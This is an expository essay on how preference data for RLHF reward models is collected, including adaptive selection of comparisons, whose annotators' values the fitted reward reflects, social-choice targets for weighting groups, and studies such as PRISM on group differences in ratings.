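# Whose values shape a reward model when preference data is collected adaptively

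## How preference data is collected and what adaptive selection changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question badly or not at all. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but it is much easier to ask a person which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Whose preferences those scores reflect depends on who makes the choices, what they see, and increasingly on an algorithm that decides what to ask next.

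### From choices to a reward

Preference data is made up of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and one person's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a review for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma. Another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change, and the annotator (the person who chooses between the responses) preferred that answer.

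Developers often buy such labels from specialist vendors. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and says a small one costs about $500,000. Where possible, the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on an unrelated model's responses help less.

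The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the response with the higher reward is 73% if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. This function maximizes the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-}))$ over all comparisons, where $y_i^{+}$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_i^{-}$ is the one they rejected. In practice, the reward model is a language model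 whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number.

The formula has terms for the prompt and each response, but none for the person. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. The fitting procedure therefore treats two annotators who disagree on principle the same way as one who is careless. Suppose many people label the same pair and the model is flexible enough to fit that pair exactly. If a fraction $p$ of them choose the first response, its fitted reward exceeds the second's by $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is 1.39 when 80% choose it and zero when they split evenly. So on any question that divides people, the mix of people who answer determines the reward.

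The developer next trains the language model, written $\pi$, to earn a high reward without straying too far from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best solution to the KL-penalized problem satisfies $r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the developer can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model to the choices. The reward is now implicit, but the same people's choices still determine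 it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical account of what annotators are for, accordingly extends almost all of its analysis to DPO.

### The adaptive loop

The simple way to collect comparisons is to draw prompts at random, generate two responses to each, and send them to whichever annotator is free. Active learning instead uses the current model to choose which data to label next.

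1. Assemble a pool of candidate comparisons that nobody has labelled yet.
2. Score each candidate with a selection rule, a formula that estimates how useful its label would be. (The literature calls this an acquisition function.)
3. Send the highest-scoring candidates to annotators.
4. Refit the reward model on all the labels collected so far.
5. Rescore the pool with the refitted model and repeat until the budget runs out.

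Liu and colleagues write the generic rule as $q_{t+1} = \arg\max_{q \in \mathcal{C}_t} A_t(q)$, where $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the pool at step $t$ and $A_t$ is the score. The subscript $t$ on the score means that the labels already collected help determine which labels come next, so an early imbalance can grow or correct itself, depending on the rule.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a complete loop of this kind in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty language models from twelve families write responses to each prompt. A set of small neural networks predicts the reward of every response, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two responses per prompt, a judge compares them, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch. The best rules matched or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs with as little as one-sixth of the labelled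 data. The judge in these experiments was a large language model, not a person. The loop also used every prompt in the pool, so selection affected which responses were compared but not whose questions were included.

Adaptive selection is meant to reduce the cost of collecting preference data. Liu and colleagues argue that because human feedback is expensive and annotators differ in reliability, collecting it is a problem of experimental design, not a passive first step. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that some response pairs are more informative than others. If everyone would choose the same response and the model already predicts that choice, the label barely changes the learned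 reward.

It is less clear whether active selection is worth the extra computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one active strategy with random selection of pairs while training four models of up to 7 billion parameters by DPO. With equal numbers of labels, active selection brought no consistent gain in how often the trained model beat its starting version, and each cycle took about twenty times as long. It did help with Gemma-2B, a small model that lost much of its general ability in some random runs but not in the active ones. Automated judges gave all the labels. If human labels cost a dollar each, the extra computing time would matter less, but active selection would still have to improve the results to be worth using. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found that uncertainty-based rules often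 beat random selection, but that random selection is sometimes competitive.

Collecting preference data involves four choices, and few systems make all of them adaptively. The developer or the algorithm chooses the prompt, which determines the topic, the language and the kind of user whose needs count. The developer or the algorithm also chooses which responses to compare, and this can alter the fitted reward even when the annotators stay the same. The annotator may be chosen too. Liu and colleagues describe methods that score every combination of comparison and annotator and query the best one. The last choice may be whether a person or a machine supplies the label. Lambert reports that a good balance seems to involve sending a set of hard items to people and most of the rest to AI judges. Human opinion then enters the data only through the items that a router classes as hard.

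Coyne lists other decisions that come before the loop starts: who qualifies as an annotator, what instructions annotators receive, how the developer checks their work, and how several answers to one item are combined into one. An algorithm can only select from the pool that these decisions leave.

### A pool of two groups

A small numerical example shows the effect of selection. In a pool of items, 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B. The groups could be speakers of two languages or people on two sides of a political question. Each item is a prompt with two responses, written by one member of the group and to be labeled by another. The budget is 1,000 labels.

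| How often the rule picks B's items | Labels from A | Labels from B | Selection ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same rate as A's (random selection) | 800 | 200 | 1.00 |
| At twice A's rate | 667 | 333 | 1.67 |
| At half A's rate | 889 | 111 | 0.56 |

The selection ratio is a group's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool. In the second row, B makes up a fifth of the pool but supplies a third of the labels, so its ratio is 0.333/0.20 = 1.67. If B's share of the pool is $s$ and the rule picks its items at $k$ times A's rate, B's share of the labels is $ks/(ks + 1 - s)$. Chance alone would not produce the lower two rows, because in random draws of 1,000 from a large pool, B's count would fall between about 175 and 225 95% of the time.

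None of these rules requires group labels. A rule that favours items with uncertain model predictions will oversample B if the model has learned less about B, and may undersample B if the model's predictions about B are confident but wrong.

Evidence from related problems is mixed. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) examines text classifiers for rare categories such as hate speech. Random sampling would find too few examples, so practitioners usually find their first ones with a keyword search, which may catch attacks on some religions and miss attacks on others. A rule that selects further examples using the resulting classifier's scores may then never pick the missing kinds, leaving later classifiers with the same gap. The closest equivalent for preferences would be a rule that favours responses the current reward model already scores highly.

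*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) found a small effect in the other direction. It measured distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained system achieves, so 1 is perfect. For the worst-served group, active sampling lowered distortion from 1.0913 to 1.0795 in a study of coffee ratings and from 1.0986 to 1.0695 in a study of rated text completions. The active and passive versions also scaled their scores differently, so the choice of pairs may not account for the whole gain. The method also built the groups into its objective, which ordinary selection rules do not do.

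Some developers of active methods do mention the risk. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) lists "neglect of minority preferences" as a possible side effect, but attributes this to the simplified model it fits, not to how it chooses queries.

Random selection is the natural baseline because, on average, it keeps the pool's proportions. It can still under-represent a group relative to the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the reward model is meant to represent. Suppose that population is half A and half B. Random selection still gives B 200 labels, so B's selection ratio measured against the target population is 0.4. The rule in the table that doubles B's rate favours B relative to the pool, but it raises this ratio only to 0.67. To reach parity, a rule would have to pick B's items at four times A's rate.

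Measuring the ratio against the pool isolates the effect of the selection rule, while measuring it against the target population also includes the effect of recruitment. A skewed pool has consequences even without adaptive selection. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) found that models for predicting offensive language performed worse when they learned from unrepresentative annotators.

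### Three meanings of "whose values"

The example has assumed that a group's prompts and labels are collected together. In real projects they often are not, and "whose values does the model learn?" can then mean three things: whose labels are in the data, whose prompts the annotators labeled, and whose preferences affect the fitted reward.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, is unusually open about how its preference data was collected. About 40 contractors labelled the data, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and hired contractors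 partly for agreeing with them on a test task. The researchers' own preferences could therefore shape the reward even if they labelled no comparisons themselves. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost, so the data seldom showed where the contractors differed.

Exact counts of each group's labels and prompts don't determine how much influence each group has on contested questions. Suppose again that A supplies 800 labels and B supplies 200, and that members of A write all the prompts. Everyone agrees on 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. The other 400 repeat one contested pair, on which nine in ten members of A prefer the first response and nine in ten members of B prefer the second. If B's annotators see only easy items, all 400 contested labels come from A, and the first response's fitted reward is higher by $\log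 9$, or about 2.2. If B's annotators see only contested items, the contested labels split evenly and the fitted rewards are equal. B supplies 20% of the labels and none of the prompts in both cases, but its share of the contested labels rises from zero in the first case to half in the second.

The Bradley-Terry formula also determines how strongly a single label affects the reward difference. The size of the label's gradient is one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model predicted a label with 90% confidence, that label has a gradient of size 0.1, while the opposite label would have one of size 0.9. Dissenting labels therefore have a large effect individually, and the fit settles where the total gradients from the two sides cancel.

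This accounting must be approximated for a full-sized reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how slightly increasing one label's weight would change the fitted model and, in turn, its error on a separate validation set. They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, after reversing 6.56% of the labels to favour long answers. Their method detected the reversed labels better than any alternative they tried, including a detector built on GPT-4o. In the unaltered data, human checkers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong.

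This method is useful for finding mistakes, but it is less suited to measuring whose preferences count because its scores depend on the validation set, as Min and colleagues stress. If members of A supplied the validation labels, honest dissent from B would tend to raise the validation error, and the method would flag it along with the mistakes. Someone has to decide whose choices belong in the validation set before interpreting the scores.

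## Deciding whose preferences the reward model should represent

The developer has to state whose preferences the reward model should represent before anyone can say whether a selection rule has distorted the data. A rule that picks group B's items at twice the rate of group A's distorts the data if the model should reflect each group's share of the pool. If the model should predict both groups equally well, the same rule partly corrects a gap in accuracy that random selection leaves in place.

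Which targets make sense depends on why the developer asks people. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide, in which case it may overrule them freely. They may supply evidence, either about a fact (is this dosage right?) or about a community's views (would people here find this offensive?). Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature drawn at random from the population, whose decisions the developer accepts even when it disagrees. Testing whether annotators agree with the developer's own answers is appropriate for the first role but defeats the purpose of the third.

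### The candidate targets

The most familiar target gives every member of a population equal weight. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, has a matching requirement called anonymity, which says that the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. The best argument for equal weight starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove one side right. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe the hope that a political justification can replace the missing proof, because everyone who lives with the system's constraints had a say in them.

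A vote records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer one response (a reward of 1 against 0.5) and the other 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 56% of choices favour the offensive response, although its average reward is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5. Giving people equal weight can therefore mean counting their votes equally or weighting their rewards equally, and here the two methods favour different responses. Developers must also choose which population the reward model should represent, because their customers, a country's adults and the whole world may have different majorities.

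Weighting people by how much the system affects them would address some of this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) starts from a stakeholder population, meaning everyone the system will affect. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, goes further and argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A patient whose insurer uses a model to assess treatment requests has more at stake than someone who asks it for a poem. Developers can easily measure how much each person uses a system, but use is a poor substitute for stakes. The patient may never use the model directly. People also use a system less when it serves them badly, so weighting by use would give them the least say even though they have the most reason to complain.

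Equal accuracy is a different kind of target because it concerns how well the model predicts each group's choices, not how many votes the group has. The model's predictions should be as reliable for B's members as for A's, and a good population average doesn't help someone in the badly predicted fifth. But a developer can reach equality by predicting A's choices worse, which benefits nobody. Equal accuracy also doesn't settle what to do when the model predicts both groups perfectly and they still disagree.

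Giving priority to those served worst avoids the first of these problems, since it never favours a loss for A that brings B no gain. Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues in a publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI in some settings and demand particular attention to the worst-off. In its strictest form, though, this target lets a tiny gain for the worst-served group outweigh any loss to everyone else. It also depends on what "worst" means, because the poorest members of a society may not be the people whose choices the reward model predicts least well.

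Some questions seem better answered by people with relevant knowledge. Conitzer and colleagues mention giving experienced evaluators more weight, which breaks anonymity, though few people would object to this for a question about dosage. Coyne applies a similar idea to harm. According to standpoint epistemology, people's social position affects what they can know, so outsiders may not foresee how a response would hurt a particular group. On this view, having a wide range of annotators matters more than having proportional numbers. But someone has to certify who has the knowledge, and expertise about facts does not obviously carry over to values.

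Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This seems to favour large electorates over experts. Steingrüber and Baum reply that the theorem could also be used to support an electorate of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which people doubt in disputes about values.

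Lastly, the developer can write its own standard and ask annotators to apply it. Coyne offers two arguments for this: a company has a reputational interest in how its product talks to people, and responsibility stays with a party that others can hold to account. The worry is that a few employees set terms for everyone else. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that the common formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives incomplete guidance and has the wrong kind of justification. Steingrüber and Baum argue that the worry depends on whether users have alternatives. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily order it elsewhere, but it may once it has become the standard way to shop. By that reasoning, a company's claim to set its own standard weakens as its product becomes harder to avoid.

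None of these targets looks right for every question, and Coyne's proposal to split the work is the most convincing answer available. Coyne would leave tone to the developer, consult the community about offensiveness, ask knowledgeable people about dosage, and let a representative body decide whether the model should take sides in political controversies. Coyne admits that this leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict. The split also matters for adaptive collection, because one selection rule applied to a mixed pool would implicitly impose a single target on all of these questions.

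### One budget, three datasets

The earlier pool is 80% A and 20% B, with 1,000 labels to buy. On the contested pair, A prefers the first response and B the second, each by nine to one. Suppose each group supplies the same share of the labels on that pair as it does overall.

| Target | Labels from A | Labels from B | Selection ratio of B against the pool | First response's lead in fitted reward |
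|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 800 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Equal accuracy | 500 | 500 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Priority to B, at three labels for each one from A | 250 | 750 | 3.75 | −0.85 |

The second row assumes that both groups' choices are equally hard to predict. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the proportional dataset leaves estimates for B twice as imprecise as those for A. The third row is for a developer that finds its current model serves B worse and decides on a ratio of three to one. Priority and equal accuracy would lead to the same dataset if "served worse" meant only "predicted worse" and more labels could close the gap, because the developer would move labels towards the worse-predicted group until the errors matched. They lead to different datasets when service covers more than prediction, for example when the finished model gives the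 answers A prefers on most contested questions.

Collecting more labels from a group helps the model estimate that group's preferences more precisely, but it also gives those preferences more weight. As the last column shows, a developer that wanted only better predictions for B has turned a clear lead for the first response into a tie. The developer can separate the two effects if it records which group each label came from. For example, it could collect 500 labels from each group, then weight each of A's labels by 1.6 and each of B's by 0.4 when fitting the model. This restores A's 80% influence and the expected lead of 1.05, while keeping the extra information about B.

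### Why choices alone point to a weighted sum

A target must also specify how to combine the groups' rewards into one score. Shirali and colleagues show that choice data allow few ways to do this. They sort people into types, each with its own reward function $r_u$, and look for a function $f$ that maps $\mathbf r$, the list of all types' rewards for a response, to a single number.

1. Only differences in reward affect choices, so no amount of choice data can reveal a constant $c_u$ added to all of type $u$'s rewards.
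2. If the data are to determine the best policy (the language model's way of responding), the constants must not affect it. The policy that solves the KL-penalized problem depends on differences between scores, so $f(\mathbf r' + \mathbf c) - f(\mathbf r + \mathbf c)$ has to be the same for every $\mathbf c$.
3. Setting $\mathbf c = -\mathbf r$ shows that this difference equals $\psi(\mathbf r' - \mathbf r)$, where $\psi(\mathbf d) = f(\mathbf d) - f(\mathbf 0)$. It follows that $\psi(\mathbf d + \mathbf e) = \psi(\mathbf d) + \psi(\mathbf e)$.
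4. If $f$ is continuous or monotone, the only solutions are linear, which gives

$$f(\mathbf r) = b + \sum_u w_u r_u.$$

Such a function is called affine: a weighted sum plus a constant. (Shirali and colleagues state the condition in terms of ranking alone, which is slightly too weak, since the exponential of a weighted sum ranks responses just as consistently. Requiring the same KL-penalized policy closes that gap.)

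Max-min, which picks the response whose lowest reward across types is highest, fails the test because adding a constant to one type's rewards can change its choice. Suppose type A gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and type B gives them 0 and 2. The minimum is 0 for the first response and 1 for the second, so max-min picks the second. If we add 10 to both of B's rewards, B would still make the same choices, but the minima become 2 and 1, so max-min picks the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies the rewards, also switches from the second response to the first. The plain average favours the second response both times.

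The proof allows proportional, equal or fixed priority weights, but not weights that depend on how well off a group already is. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight everyone equally and say that anything else needs strong justification, but that is a moral judgement separate from the proof. Even equal weights do not guarantee equal influence, because the Bradley-Terry model measures reward relative to the noise in a person's answers. Someone who answers consistently therefore gets larger reward differences than someone who hesitates or hurries, and has more influence on the sum.

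Proposals for max-min start from a different aim. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) seeks a single model that honours diverse preferences without bias against groups such as minorities, and takes its objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\; F_u(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$ gets from policy $\pi$ . This only makes sense if reward levels are comparable between groups, which choices alone cannot establish. A defender of max-min can reject the premise that choices are all there is to go on, and put everyone's rewards on a common scale from 0 to 1. Another way out is to measure each group's gain over the starting model, so that the unknown constant cancels. That escapes the theorem because a response's score then depends on the rewards of other responses too. Both repairs assume that one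 unit of reward matters equally to A and to B. Someone who thinks that abandoning a minority is worse than making this assumption will accept it, and the theorem gives no reason not to.

The choice of objective affects what data the developer must collect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. With one comparison per annotator, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preference types. This result applies to models that compute reward as a weighted sum of known features. The form of these models fixes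 the zero point of the reward scale, which choices alone do not determine.

Weighted sums also need more than anonymous comparisons, since Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average reward across types from such data. A developer that discards annotator identities therefore rules out most of these targets.

### Who sets the weights, and over which groups

*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a formula for weighting seven stakeholder groups, including affected communities, regulators and industry representatives. Each group gets a score that includes terms for expertise and impact. Its weight is proportional to the exponential of that score, so a group that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. The formula makes the weights explicit, which is useful, but whoever scores the expertise and sets the coefficients effectively decides them.

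Conitzer and colleagues suggest involving the people affected through representative panels such as citizens' assemblies, through elected representatives, or by letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. Some evidence suggests that public input changes the resulting model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of AI developers' documentation, describes an experiment that compared Anthropic's principles for its model with principles based on the views of 1,000 US adults. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on many dimensions and engaged more readily with contentious topics.

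Steingrüber and Baum raise two problems for any such procedure. Its rules, such as equal votes or open deliberation, are themselves normative and need a justification from outside the procedure. And everyone may agree on too little to guide a model. The first problem applies at least as much to a company that decides alone, so it is hardly a reason to leave the weights with the company. The second is stronger and helps explain why they favour mixtures of expert judgement and public input, along with safeguards against monopoly.

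However many labels a developer collects, it still has to decide how to weight people's preferences. Steingrüber and Baum point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a technique for putting norms into a model and is compatible with any way of choosing those norms. Coyne adds that annotators have authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by them. A developer that advertises public input but keeps control can appear to pass on responsibility for decisions it made itself.

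The developer must also decide which units to weight, and the usual choice is demographic groups. They are easy to record and audit, and they often match the lines along which people suffer discrimination. But members of a group can disagree with each other. One in ten members of B in the example sides with A, and real groups may be more divided. If every person counts equally, groups matter only as a check on sampling. But the outcome depends on how the developer draws the groups if each group gets equal weight. Splitting B in half and weighting all three groups equally would raise B's total share from a half to two-thirds, even though nobody had changed their mind.

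The alternative is to find groups from annotators' choices. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish between forming groups before collecting feedback, for example one per country, and forming them afterwards based on what people said. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a reward model to each cluster of annotators, and one that, without clustering, fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. Groups found from choices fit the data better, but they can be hard to name, so a person cannot easily complain that the model neglects one of them.

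Developers can also use several reward models to train several language models, so they do not need one set of weights. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up because its members cannot agree on a restaurant. But they note that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals may come into conflict.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to represent

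All of these targets are built from people's choices. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as things a system might align with. A comparison records a revealed preference, which is what someone picked on one occasion, perhaps quickly and for pay. The same person might choose differently with more information, or pick the flattering answer while knowing that the blunt one serves them better.

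People become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences, as in studies of who should receive a donated kidney. Conitzer and colleagues are wary of correcting for this indecision. A correction assumes that people have "true" values behind their hesitation. That may be false, and the hesitation may itself be informative. Someone with the power to correct answers could also use it to remove inconvenient ones.

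People may also misreport deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the evaluator lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. The median would stay at 6 whatever the evaluator reported. Comparisons allow less exaggeration than ratings, but an annotator who knows that the developer gives their group extra weight has more to gain from misreporting.

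One approach is to have people judge principles instead of responses. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a version in which each principle is treated as a voter that ranks the possible answers, and a further rule combines the rankings. This makes the reasons behind a score easier to inspect, though someone still has to choose the principles and their weights. Preferences remain reasonable evidence about taste and tone, but they are weak evidence at best about facts. Even a representative majority's preference for the wrong dose would not justify recommending it.

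### What developers disclose

Chalkidis used ten questions to review the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The developers of all six aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. In about half of the cases, the documents do not state who chose these objectives, and Chalkidis concludes that it was most likely the development teams, acting for their companies. So in practice the target is usually the developer's own standard, though developers often don't say so.

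Even when a developer states a standard, it may not use the same one throughout. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. For most later models, Chalkidis found little on how annotators should resolve conflicts between these criteria.

Developers publish even less information about the annotators. The InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's early work give demographics; Anthropic's crowdworkers all lived in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree. Meta's report on Llama 2 describes screening tests and about 1.4 million comparisons, but not how many annotators there were or who they were. Google states that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but does not specify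 whether these include preference labels. The Gemma and Qwen documents do not describe how the companies recruited annotators.

Disclosure has also declined over time. OpenAI published no annotator details from GPT-4 onwards, and Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only that data-work platforms engage and manage the workers. Chalkidis suggests several causes, including commercial secrecy and the growing use of AI-generated labels. The reports for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how the companies used human preference data. The survey ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it does not cover 2026 models.

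Of the six families, only Claude has a public preference dataset, which contains about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. For the other five, outsiders have neither a stated target population nor a count of labels by group, so they cannot calculate a selection ratio.

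## Finding out which groups of annotators disagree

A group's selection ratio matters only if its members choose differently from everyone else. If 70% of group A and 70% of group B prefer the first of two responses, the expected fitted reward is the same whether B supplies 10% or 50% of the labels. In the two-group example, 90% of one group was assumed to prefer one response in a contested pair, and 90% of the other group to prefer the alternative. Real groups of annotators seldom disagree that strongly, and which groups disagree depends on the question.

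### PRISM: topics, rankings and the seat of power

Most preference datasets don't record who gave each label. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to fix this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 participants, all English speakers, through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Samples of 300 each in the United States and Britain roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 other country-specific studies, with quotas to keep any one region from dominating. The sample still leans White, Western and educated.

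Participants first described their background and what they wanted from an AI model. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings were stored as numbers from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. A developer can turn the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one.

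The survey already suggests where to expect disagreement. Nearly all participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average score for how important it was that a model reflect their values was 54, with scores spread widely on both sides.

The first of three case studies examined whether different people bring up different topics. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion changed the chance of raising each one, holding the type of conversation fixed. Of the coefficients, 11% were significant at the 99% level, where chance alone would give about 1%. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and people from the United States asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But in 84% of the small clusters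 of similar prompts, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would predict. One cluster, which asked whether God exists, had prompts from seven religious and seven irreligious people. People also rated answers differently when the prompt was the same. So a rule that picks prompts by topic will change the mix of people somewhat, but topic is a poor proxy for identity.

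The second case study ranked the models by how often each beat the others. Mistral-7b gained seven places when only participants in Africa were counted, llama-7b lost seven in Asia, and palm-2 lost four in the United States. These shifts are hard to interpret because random samples of 100 people were noisy enough to spread the collective preference fairly evenly over the top ten models. Performance also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and badly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the reverse.

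In the third, Kirk and colleagues took the model that a small sample of people rated highest on average and tested how well it served a wider population. Their measures were the model's average rating and how often people rated it first when it was among the opening responses. They repeated this many times with samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from a representative sample, and with samples of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

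Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model, and samples of US men served the US population worse than representative samples did. But panels of 100 White Americans appeared to do better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, and worse for non-White participants. A likely reason is that most people in the US sample are White, so an all-White panel identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer that checked only the population average would conclude that leaving out non-White annotators had improved the data.

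No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of coming first when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. Its chance of beating all 20 rivals must be lower.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a newer and much larger study, gives firmer estimates of the group differences. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. Each of 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the same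 British age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Ranks exaggerate such differences when models are close together, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The study also collected its data adaptively, using an algorithm that chose, separately for each group, the pairs of models whose outcome was most uncertain. The groups therefore judged different sets of pairs, and the researchers needed a statistical model to make their answers comparable.

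### Training on one group's feedback

Differences between groups' ratings may not carry over to the models trained on them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* by training separate models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Everyone's items came from the same set of 1,761 prompts and responses about gender. This avoids a problem with PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts, so a difference between groups could partly reflect what they talked about.

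Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants, and conservatives about 27% higher than liberals. (The percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale.)

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black annotators, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated the experiment with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained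 on White annotators' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black annotators'. The gender difference did not appear in emotional awareness, and the other two differences did not appear in toxicity.

Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses, but models trained on their ratings displayed less of it. If participants give high ratings to responses that GPT-4o-mini would rate low, a model trained on those ratings will score lower when GPT-4o-mini is the judge. The experiment therefore shows that group differences in ratings carry over into the trained models, but not that liberal or White feedback is better, because another judge might have reversed the order.

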